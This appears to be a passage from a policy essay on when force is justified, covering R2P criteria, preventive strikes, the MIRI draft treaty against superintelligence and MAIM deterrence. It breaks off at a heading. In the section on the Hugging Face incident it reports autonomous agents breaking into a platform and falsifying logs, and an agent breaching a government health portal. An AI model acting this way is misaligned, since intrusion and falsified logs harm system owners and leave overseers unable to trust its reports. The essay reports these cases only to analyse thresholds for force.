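| Subject | Brazil, 2011 | Ruan, 2012 | Britain, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes force | The Security Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly | The Security Council alone | No outside body |
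| Other measures | States must exhaust all peaceful means | States must exhaust all diplomatic and political means | There must be no practicable alternative |
| Aim | The objectives that the Council has set | To prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, and not to overthrow a government | To relieve humanitarian need |
| Consequences | Force must never cause more harm than it was authorized to prevent | No test | No test |
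| Control during the operation | The Council monitors how states interpret and carry out the mandate | The UN monitors and evaluates the operation | Force must stay within strict limits of time and scope, with no outside monitor |
| Afterwards | Intervening states are accountable to the Council | Intervening states are accountable and support reconstruction | No test |

Brazil and Ruan both wanted outside control to continue during the fighting. The 2001 tests apply mainly to the decision to intervene, although right intention and proportional means also matter for how an operation is run. Brazil wanted its conditions to apply from the day the Council adopts a resolution until it ends the mandate.

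Monitoring alone would not have let the Council stop the campaign in Libya. The mandate had no end date, so ending it would have taken a new resolution, which three of the states doing the bombing could have vetoed. With a time limit, the coalition would have needed a new vote to continue once the mandate expired. Brazil wanted mandates limited in time as well as scope.

Time limits have their own drawbacks, since an opponent of the operation can veto its renewal and the target can try to hold out until the deadline. Cross-border aid to Syria faced a milder version of the veto problem. The Council had to renew its permission for the convoys, and Russia used the renewals to help cut the number of approved crossings from four to one by 2020. In July 2023 it vetoed a further extension.

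Brazil's first version went further than the 2001 tests on last resort by calling for a strict chronological sequence from prevention to force. E-IR warns that this could lead to far fewer interventions. Taken literally, it would require states to try measures that have no chance of working while people die. Brazil soon retreated from this position, and in 2016 it still endorsed a sequence but said only that measures "can and frequently should" follow one. It also argued that states could often meet their responsibility without force, or with sanctions if they needed coercion.

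Ruan's version is stricter about who may authorize force because it excludes the General Assembly as well as coalitions. It also requires an operation to protect civilians and regional peace, not a particular faction or army. NATO could hardly have met that condition in Libya once its aircraft were helping rebels to advance. Ruan clearly wanted the criteria to restrain force, since the same article dismisses R2P as the latest Western pretext for interfering in other countries.

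Gulf News' *Protecting civilians responsibly* describes a later debate in Beijing where Chinese participants set out the idea in terms much closer to the 2001 report. They wanted the Council to grant a mandate only if legitimate intention, last resort, proportionality and balance of consequences were clearly satisfied, and the others present strongly supported this. Wary governments might therefore accept criteria that limit those acting for the Council, even if they still reject criteria that could be used in place of its authorization. No Council resolution appears to have adopted either the Brazilian or the Chinese version.

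### Britain's test for itself

The British test applies to the opposite situation, in which a state wants to use force and the Council will not authorize it. Britain had sent NATO allies a set of conditions very similar to its 2013 wording in October 1998, before the bombing of Yugoslavia. It could therefore fairly claim that it had held the same position for years and had not invented a rule to suit the occasion.

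But Britain set these conditions itself rather than agreeing them with other states. The first requires that the evidence of distress be "generally accepted by the international community as a whole". The test names no body to determine whether other states accept the evidence, so the British government decides.

When Britain joined the strikes on Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, it published a statement saying that all three conditions were met. International chemical weapons inspectors had not yet reached the site. In 2023 they concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack, so Britain had probably been right about who was responsible.

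Russia asked the Council to condemn the strikes, but only China and Bolivia joined it in voting for the draft. Eight members voted against and four abstained. The vote shows little support for condemning the strikes, but it does not show support for Britain's legal claim. France and the United States did not rely on Britain's legal test.

Publishing the test did let critics judge the strikes against it. In an opinion for the opposition Labour Party, Dapo Akande, an international lawyer at Oxford, rejected the government's legal position and doubted that the strikes met even the government's own conditions. A self-declared test can therefore expose a government to criticism at home, but it offers weaker protection to other countries because the government can rewrite it.

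### Review before and after the use of force

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to solve the problem of states judging their own case. Their first proposal, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), concerned military action against harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. The 2001 report does not allow such action, which carries a greater risk of error because the evidence is weaker. Buchanan and Keohane argued that it could be justified only within an institution that holds accountable both those who propose it and those who oppose it.

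A state proposing preventive war would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Council and agree beforehand to let an impartial body evaluate the results. Afterwards, that body would examine whether the state's claims had been accurate and its force proportionate. It would also examine the claims of states that had opposed action, and either side could face sanctions. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own review procedures.

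*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, explains what such a review would involve. The intervening states would have to give the independent body free access to the country. The body would report on the effects of the intervention and on whether the earlier assessment of the danger had been credible.

The scheme addresses the weakness Bellamy identified. Governments would still disagree about the facts before a war, but they would know that someone would later check them. In 2003, for example, the coalition would have had to answer for its claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Penalizing mistaken opposition is just as important, because a member that blocks a justified rescue currently faces almost no penalty.

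The proposal assumes that reviewers can tell bad judgement from bad luck. If a coalition destroys a weapon before anyone uses it, the reviewers still have to estimate whether anyone would have used it. If the Council refuses to act and nothing happens, its refusal looks wise even if the danger was real. Reviewers would do better to ask whether each side's claims were reasonable on the evidence it had, but they would still need access to intelligence that governments prefer to hide.

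The proposal also makes a larger assumption, that powerful states would accept punishment. The permanent members can block sanctions against themselves in the Council, so other states would have to impose the penalties and risk retaliation. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) challenged the proposal on moral grounds, arguing that a correct procedure and an accurate forecast do not by themselves justify attacking a country that has not yet attacked anyone.

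### Consent in advance

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had lost confidence in the democratic coalition. They worried that democracies might still use protection as a cover for strategic aims. They also worried that democratic leaders answer to their voters, not to the people they bomb. They expected Russia and China to see the coalition as a hostile alliance. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Chinese participants objected at length to a similar idea.

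Buchanan and Keohane kept the principle that the Council is a legitimate authority but not the only possible one. In their new proposal, a democratic government authorizes a chosen group of states to intervene on its own territory if specified events occur. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. An elected government signs a contract with guarantor states, which also help it to strengthen its ability to keep order. The parties report the contract to the Council and register it with the UN.
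2. The contract specifies what would permit intervention, such as a violent coup or mass atrocities that the elected government can no longer control. Gradual authoritarian change by an elected government does not count, because it is too hard to define.
3. If such an event occurs and the Council does not act, the designated guarantors may intervene without its authorization.
4. A legitimate government can withdraw its consent at any time, but people who have seized power by force cannot.
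5. The Council can void the contract by a procedural vote of nine members, with no veto, for example because the government has stopped holding fair elections.

Such a contract solves the problem of sovereignty more cleanly than R2P, because the state concerned has agreed to the conditions and chosen who may enforce them. Some lawyers would object that a state cannot consent to force against itself. Buchanan and Keohane answer that the contract is really with the country's people, and that guarantors would use force only against those who had taken power from them.

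The arrangement also gives rebels no incentive to provoke a massacre, since it excludes intervention on behalf of a popular movement challenging the state. But it could create a moral hazard for governments, which may repress their opponents more readily if they expect foreign troops to save them. Buchanan and Keohane recognize this danger and would make the contract void if the government abandoned democratic standards or threatened its neighbours.

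Advance consent to intervention does little for people whose established government is killing them. A dictator would not qualify to sign such a contract, so one could not have covered Syria in 2011. A contract might have helped in Myanmar in 2021 if the elected government had signed it before the coup and the guarantors had been willing to fight Myanmar's army. Buchanan and Keohane concede that guarantors might break their promise, but they hope that clear conditions would at least make doing so damaging to a guarantor's reputation.

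They also rely on the Council to stop dangerous contracts, and that safeguard is weaker than it appears. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, but in 1945 the major powers claimed they could veto the preliminary question of whether a decision is procedural. A permanent member acting as guarantor could use that claim to protect its own contract.

In Cyprus in 1974, Turkey went beyond its mandate as a guarantor. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act, separately if necessary, solely to restore the island's constitutional order. In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the president, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The coup government collapsed within days, but in August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The treaty set a clear condition, named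 the guarantors and limited their purpose, but it gave no body the power to decide when that purpose had been achieved.

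## Written conditions for force against weapons programmes and AI projects

Most of the conditions described so far apply to governments or armed groups that are killing people or are about to. A programme to build a dangerous weapon may harm nobody for years, and once the weapon exists it may be too late to stop anyone from using it. Some writers have therefore tried to set conditions for acting earlier, first against nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and more recently against AI projects.

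### The duty to prevent

Lee Feinstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a dean at Princeton, proposed extending R2P from massacres to weapons. Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), in *A Duty to Prevent*, argued that states have a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from rulers "without internal checks on their power". They called this a corollary of R2P. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

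1. Under R2P, sovereignty does not protect a government from outside action when its people face mass killing.
2. A ruler whom nobody at home can restrain might use such weapons to kill on the same scale.
3. Closed societies are hard to inspect, so other states may discover the danger too late.
4. Undoing a nuclear programme is far harder than preventing one, so states should act early, mostly by means short of force.

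The duty would shift the burden of proof from the governments that suspect a weapons programme to the government they suspect. Feinstein and Slaughter imagined that inspectors had searched Iraq in 2003 and found the intention and capacity to build weapons, but no weapons. They thought the inspectors should have stayed even so. They wanted the Security Council to treat Iraq as a special concern from the beginning, send in many inspectors and try to prosecute Saddam Hussein for his crimes of the 1980s.

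For force itself, they adopted conditions close to the precautionary tests. States must first try every non-military alternative that is not futile, and then use the smallest, shortest and least intense operation that would work. The objective must be "reasonably attainable when measured against the likelihood of making matters worse". They preferred that the Security Council decide, then the regional organization most affected, then another regional organization such as NATO. Coalitions and single states could act only after good-faith attempts at all of these. In a separate piece, *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter compared military intervention to a police search, which requires a warrant. That comparison fits badly with the joint article's last option, because police may not search a house after a judge has refused the warrant.

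The proposal has no equivalent of the just cause threshold. Feinstein and Slaughter quoted the 2001 report's general principle about populations "suffering serious harm", but not its stricter conditions for military force. They did not specify how close a government must be to a weapon or how strong the evidence must be. But they limited the duty to cases where acting on it would do some good, so it covered Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not China, even under Mao.

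Gareth Evans, the co-chair of the 2001 commission, objected to the proposal that April in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (Evans 2004), complaining that it judged governments by what they are rather than what they do. He wanted rules that treat Norway and North Korea alike. He also thought the bar for coercion was too low, and that weapons programmes did not need a new principle. The Charter already has rules on self-defence and threats to peace, but it has little basis for intervening in purely internal atrocities, which is the gap R2P was meant to fill. Evans feared that governments would reject R2P altogether if they came to associate it with disarming unpopular regimes.

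Evans was slightly unfair about Iraq, since the response Feinstein and Slaughter described there was inspection and prosecution. But his main objection is sound. A list of precautionary tests cannot replace a threshold, because a government could use minimal force, as a last resort and with good prospects of success, against a danger that does not exist.

### Imminence

Some lawyers read Article 51 of the Charter literally, as allowing a state to defend itself only once an armed attack has begun. Many governments accept a wider right, which lawyers trace to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". On this view, a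 state may strike missiles that an enemy is preparing to launch, but not a factory that might produce missiles next year.

The first of these strikes would be pre-emptive and the second preventive, but governments blur the terms. The 2002 American security strategy used the language of pre-emption for dangers that were not imminent. Lango, who has written on preventive war and just war principles, considered "pre-emptive" misleading and preferred "preventive". He concentrated on action that the Security Council authorizes.

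The High-level Panel, whose five criteria Annan took up in 2005, accepted preventive force only with the Security Council's authorization. A state could defend itself against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. It had to take evidence of more distant threats to the Council. The Panel reasoned that if the Council refused, there would by definition still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for asking the Council again. It also warned that letting one state act alone against a distant threat would mean letting all states do so.

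The Panel's argument about time does not account for cases where the last good opportunity to stop a programme comes long before any attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. Israel argued that bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Nobody claimed that an Iraqi nuclear attack was days away, and the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

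Some lawyers have since proposed a looser meaning of imminence. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed factors for judging whether an attack by a terrorist group is imminent, including its probability and scale and whether the state would have another opportunity to prevent it. Considering the last opportunity deals with the Osirak problem, but it makes the right to strike depend partly on the attacker's own weapons. A state whose bombs cannot reach a deeply buried plant could claim its last opportunity had come years before a better-armed ally would have to act.

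Evidence is a problem under any definition. Feinstein and Slaughter admitted that clear proof of an imminent threat is rare, and cited the 1998 American strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, where the evidence of chemical weapons remained thin. Because of this difficulty, Evans argued that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, the more multilateral support a state needs before it acts.

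### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and missile forces and killing its commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect two days later.

Both governments claimed self-defence. Israel described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as an imminent threat to its existence. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. Israel's defenders added that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since they exchanged missile attacks in 2024, so the strikes did not start a new one. If so, Israel did not need to show that an attack was imminent, but it still had to show that the strikes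 were necessary and proportionate.

The evidence of capability was strong, because international inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. But there was only weak evidence that an attack was imminent. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When the bombing began, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce one within a year, or perhaps within months. Even on his estimate there was time to go to the Council, so the strikes were preventive in the Panel's terms. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet in Oman on 15 June, which makes it hard to argue that the strikes were a last resort.

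The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and about twenty Arab and Muslim governments condemned its attack on Iran. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that one could consider it legitimate to neutralize Iran's nuclear facilities but that the American strikes had no legal basis, a verdict close to the Kosovo commission's "illegal but legitimate". Unlike in 1981, the Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the attack. The lack of a resolution is poor evidence that the law has changed, because this time one of the attackers was the United States, which has a veto.

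The strikes' effect on Iran's programme is disputed. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Iranian authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. The reasonable prospects test would have required them to weigh a delay of uncertain length against the loss of inspections and the risk of another war.

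### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed conditions for force against AI projects appear to be in a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that ASI built with current methods could kill everyone, but they concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

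The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Members would ban training runs (the computation that creates an AI model) above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. The training limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation.

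Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor that breaks these rules. They include sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware by military means. A member needs "credible evidence" that someone is conducting activities aimed at artificial superintelligence (ASI), or "imminently intends" to conduct them.

The draft avoids most arguments about a developer's aims. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is assumed to be trying to build ASI, and the text provides no way to rebut the assumption. The limits therefore set a numerical threshold for AI, as Pape's "thousands" was meant to do for massacres, but a more precise one. They also apply to every country's conduct, as Evans wanted. However, the draft's measure, computation, is only an indirect measure of danger, unlike the deaths Pape counted.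 The head of the coalition's technical body can also change the limits immediately for up to thirty days if delay would be a security risk, so a legal training run could suddenly become grounds for Protective Action.

The word "imminently" is misleading in Article XII. The law of self-defence and the 2001 report require the harm itself to be close, but Article XII requires only that the forbidden work is about to start, which could be years before anyone builds an ASI. The draft calls such action "pre-emptive" and bases it on Article 51, but much of it would be the kind of preventive force that the High-level Panel reserved for the Council.

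Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet computer sabotage of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes of June 2025. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but they are weak evidence that the law permits it, since governments disputed the legality of both bombing campaigns and no government has formally admitted to Stuxnet.

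### Inspections and deadlines

ICISS never found a body that could establish the facts beyond dispute. The draft treaty handles this problem better because its members agree to inspections in advance. Under Article X, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the coalition's Executive Council approves, the country concerned must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort.

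Under Article XI, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to the Executive Council, which has no deadline. The timetable is meant to be fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but the text does not require them to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

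Under the draft, the Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Each could therefore block action in the cases that would worry the other most, such as an inspection of its own sites.

### How the draft compares with the six tests

| ICISS test | Closest provision in the draft treaty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Credible evidence of work aimed at ASI, or of an imminent intention to start it | The work must be under way or imminent, but the harm need not be |
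| Right intention | No use as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims | The acting state must publish its purpose, but it needs no partners or regional support |
| Last resort | Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first | States can skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" |
| Proportional means | Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must end when the threat does | States limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
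| Reasonable prospects | None | States need not ask whether the action would work or would make matters worse |
| Right authority | Any member can decide to act | Review comes only afterwards |

The exception to last resort could make the requirement ineffective. ICISS also let states skip measures, but only if they had reasonable grounds for believing those measures would fail. The draft requires only that time be short. Scher and colleagues argue throughout that AI develops fast and unpredictably, so a government could describe almost any unauthorized training run as time-sensitive.

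The ban on regime change is easier to respect here than in a humanitarian intervention. When a government is massacring its people, its leaders may be the danger, whereas an AI project depends on chips, electricity and buildings, which an attacker can destroy without replacing the government. The draft also bans annexation and permanent occupation, but not temporary occupation.

Some of its provisions are stricter than anything in the 2001 report. The acting state must publish a statement that names its targets, explains its purpose and commits it to stopping once stated conditions are met. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the project's chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the state itself decides that the threat is over. NATO faced no comparable conditions in Libya. But the state can delay the statement until "security permits",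 so it might never have to publish one for covert sabotage. The United States and China can also veto the technical body's decisions, so either could probably block a certification that would end its own operation.

None of the nine paragraphs of Article XII contains a reasonable prospects criterion. The nearest wording is the requirement that actions be "necessary and proportionate" to prevent the forbidden work, and a lawyer could argue that a hopeless attack is never necessary. The draft also acknowledges that Protective Actions are harmful and could escalate, but it does not require anyone to weigh the risk that a strike could stop a project and still start a nuclear war. The later review covers only whether an action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

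Scher and colleagues more likely omitted the test because of the scale of the harm they fear than because of their subject, since Feinstein and Slaughter included such a test for weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single ASI to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and almost any harm done to prevent that can look acceptable. But the comparison justifies a strike only if the strike is likely to prevent the catastrophe.

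### Self-judgement and outsiders

Article XII sets a criterion for using force and authorizes members to act when they believe it is met. A member that believes it has credible evidence needs no further permission, much like a state under attack under Article 51. The other members promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. If China bombed an American data centre and the attack met the treaty's conditions, the United States would already have agreed not to retaliate.

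The Executive Council decides afterwards whether an attack was justified. Since the Council needs consensus, China could block a finding against itself, and Washington would then have to accept China's judgement or reject it and retaliate. Buchanan and Keohane wanted an impartial body to carry out such reviews, but under the draft the attacker may judge its own case. The penalties also fit poorly. They are those the draft sets for illegal AI work, such as extra monitoring, giving up hardware or sanctions, and they do not include compensation for people harmed by a mistaken attack.

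The draft treaty applies to non-members too, because an ASI built anywhere would endanger everyone. That makes sense as strategy, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties when obligations conflict. Members could waive their own right to retaliate, but if Russia, for example, stayed out and they bombed its data centres, it would still have that right.

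A state that left the treaty would also remain subject to Protective Actions. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of the case of North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. Because consent is almost impossible to withdraw once given, these terms may discourage states from joining.

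Scher and colleagues recognize that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential, and because written conditions allow safeguards against abuse.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Others think the threat of force can work without a treaty. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The three argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the technology or loses it, so rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to start such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),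 by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They present MAIM mainly as a description of what rival powers already face, and see no need for "lengthy treaty negotiations". A state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk.

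This leaves each state to set its own threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger and want governments to make their escalation ladders clear, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. These measures would be partial criteria. They object to a moratorium mainly because they think a treaty without verification or a threat of force would be ineffective. The MIRI draft has both, so the two proposals are more alike than they appear. The important difference is whether states agree beforehand on what would justify an attack.

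Critics doubt that deterrence would work without such agreement. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires clearly communicated red lines that states can monitor, and rivals able and willing to act. Security at AI projects would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining weak enough for rival governments to get in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could disagree about whether the same project had crossed a red line.

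The means of attack also matter, because a government might accept a corrupted training run without responding but could hardly ignore a burning data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) regards carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to a race, but also counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. If governments believe that a sufficiently powerful AI would let its owner dominate all the others, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival getting it.

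The nuclear analogy also has a limit, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the first strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 when it has a one in ten chance. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting the safer choice. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across cognitive tasks, the paper assumes that the winner would dominate completely, so the loser could not retaliate.

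This does not refute MAIM, because sabotage is supposed to happen before anyone wins, but it means the threat works only until then. A rival that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act, so it has a reason to strike early on weak evidence, as with Osirak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that rivals might even accept a risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. It surveys ways for a leading state to reassure them, such as costly signals and limits built into AI hardware.

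### Whether fear would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubted that a treaty would need such strong enforcement. They argued that if leaders understood that a race to ASI could bring war, loss of control or the end of their own political system, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

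They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

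The result depends on the payoff for racing alone. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of a race value mutual restraint at 3 for each state and winning alone at 4. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to hold back would not change the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs, as do Katzke and Futerman, because the supposed winner might lose control of the AI it had built. A government confident of keeping control would accept them.

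Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, but fear does not always restrain even these states. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore build ASI.

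Scher and colleagues want force to be available against actors who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. Governments that fear such a superintelligence are the most likely to join a treaty and the least likely to need the threat of force. The conditions for force would therefore matter most against governments that do not share this fear and have not signed, but the draft's legal basis is weakest in those cases.

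## The six tests applied to a reckless AGI project

A state that has joined no agreement on AI is a good case for seeing whether the 2001 tests could apply to AI. Suppose one government, the accuser, receives intelligence about such a state, the host. Satellite images show a new building with its own power station. Customs records suggest that front companies bought about 10,000 advanced AI chips. An informant claims that a team in the building is training a model to automate AI research, without outside safety checks. The host denies this and refuses to admit visitors.

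If the informant is right, this is a reckless AGI project. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such AI could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The accuser has to decide whether it may use force to stop the run. The case, including its probabilities and death tolls, is invented for illustration.

### Just cause without casualties

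The accuser can make a respectable argument from the wording of the 2001 ICISS report. It allowed force against large-scale loss of life that was "apprehended" as well as actual, and it counted deaths caused by a state's neglect. A government that lets engineers build a system they cannot control might cause deaths through neglect, without intending harm. If the worst forecasts are right, more people would die than in any massacre, and after the first deaths it could be too late to prevent the rest.

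But the same report required the harm to be "imminently likely" and asked for clear evidence. Before a massacre, observers can look for militias, weapons deliveries and earlier killings, and nobody doubts that armed men can kill civilians. Experts on AI, by contrast, disagree about whether the feared catastrophe would happen at all. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

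Those answers also concern AI in general, while the accuser needs to know how likely this particular run is to cause a catastrophe. A survey cannot establish that, and there is no record of similar disasters from which to calculate a frequency, as insurers do for fires.

The project would also endanger everyone else along with the host's citizens, and the accuser would mainly be protecting its own population. The co-chairs of ICISS treated the use of force to protect a state's own population as a separate problem. The tests may still be a useful checklist for that problem, but the accuser could not claim that governments had accepted them for it in 2005.

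### Thresholds that outsiders could observe

Since there are no casualties to count, a threshold for AI would have to use something else that outsiders can observe. The table compares four possibilities.

| Threshold | How outsiders might detect it | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Estimates from the number of chips, their power use and how long they run | Smaller runs that better algorithms have made dangerous | Large runs that produce harmless models |
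| Size of a chip cluster | Sales records, satellite images and electricity use | Work that a developer spreads over many small sites | Data centres that only run existing models for customers |
| Measured capabilities | Tests on the finished model | Dangerous abilities that the tests do not cover, and any model that outsiders cannot test | Capable models whose developers keep them under control |
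| Incidents | Reports from victims, system logs and whistleblowers | Projects that cause no visible trouble before a catastrophe | Accidents at projects that are otherwise careful |

Computation is the easiest of these to write into a rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale AI becomes particularly dangerous, and they set their limit low, at 10^24 operations, because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about five times that many operations to train, so crossing the limit cannot by itself show that mass deaths are likely.

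The limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with the same computation more capable each year. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after three years what had previously taken 8 × 10^24. To control the same danger, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more ordinary research.

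A cluster of chips is easier to find than a training run, because chips are expensive and need a great deal of electricity. But the chips may be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to distinguish these uses reliably. The accuser has no such access, so it may know where the chips are but not what they are being used for.

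Measured capabilities are closest to the actual danger. An accuser learns more from finding that a model can do most of the work of an AI research team than from the number of operations used to train it. But testers can only measure this once the model exists, and they need the host's cooperation or a stolen copy. Even then, as Scher and colleagues point out, developers cannot be certain how a model would behave in situations unlike those in its training.

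None of these measures would justify force on its own. A large cluster could justify a request for inspection, and evidence of dangerous capabilities could justify stronger pressure. The host's refusal to admit inspectors would add to the suspicion but would not prove anything, because a government may want to protect military or commercial secrets, or may want its enemies to believe it has a weapon when it does not.

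### The Hugging Face incident

A threshold based on an incident seems to avoid the need to forecast, because something has already gone wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity.

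The break-in would not meet any version of just cause in the 2001 or 2005 texts. It involved none of the four crimes and no reported deaths, far short of Pape's "thousands". A state would struggle to call it an armed attack under Article 51 of the Charter, since most governments reserve that term for cyber operations with effects comparable to those of conventional weapons.

If the MIRI draft had been in force, the question would instead have been whether OpenAI had trained the models above the limit without authorization. The break-in would have been neither necessary nor sufficient for Protective Action, although it would have strengthened the argument that a developer could not contain its own systems.

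The incident does meet a lower threshold, the one for notifying another government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would likely notify each other if an agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These conditions are reasonable for notification, but they would lead to absurd results if they were used to authorize force. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and such a breach would not justify Australia bombing an American data centre.

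Using incidents as grounds for force would also discourage developers from reporting them. A company that discloses a failed safety exercise lets other developers avoid the same mistake. If disclosure could lead to an attack, the company's government would have a strong reason to keep the failure secret.

### How often an alarm would be right

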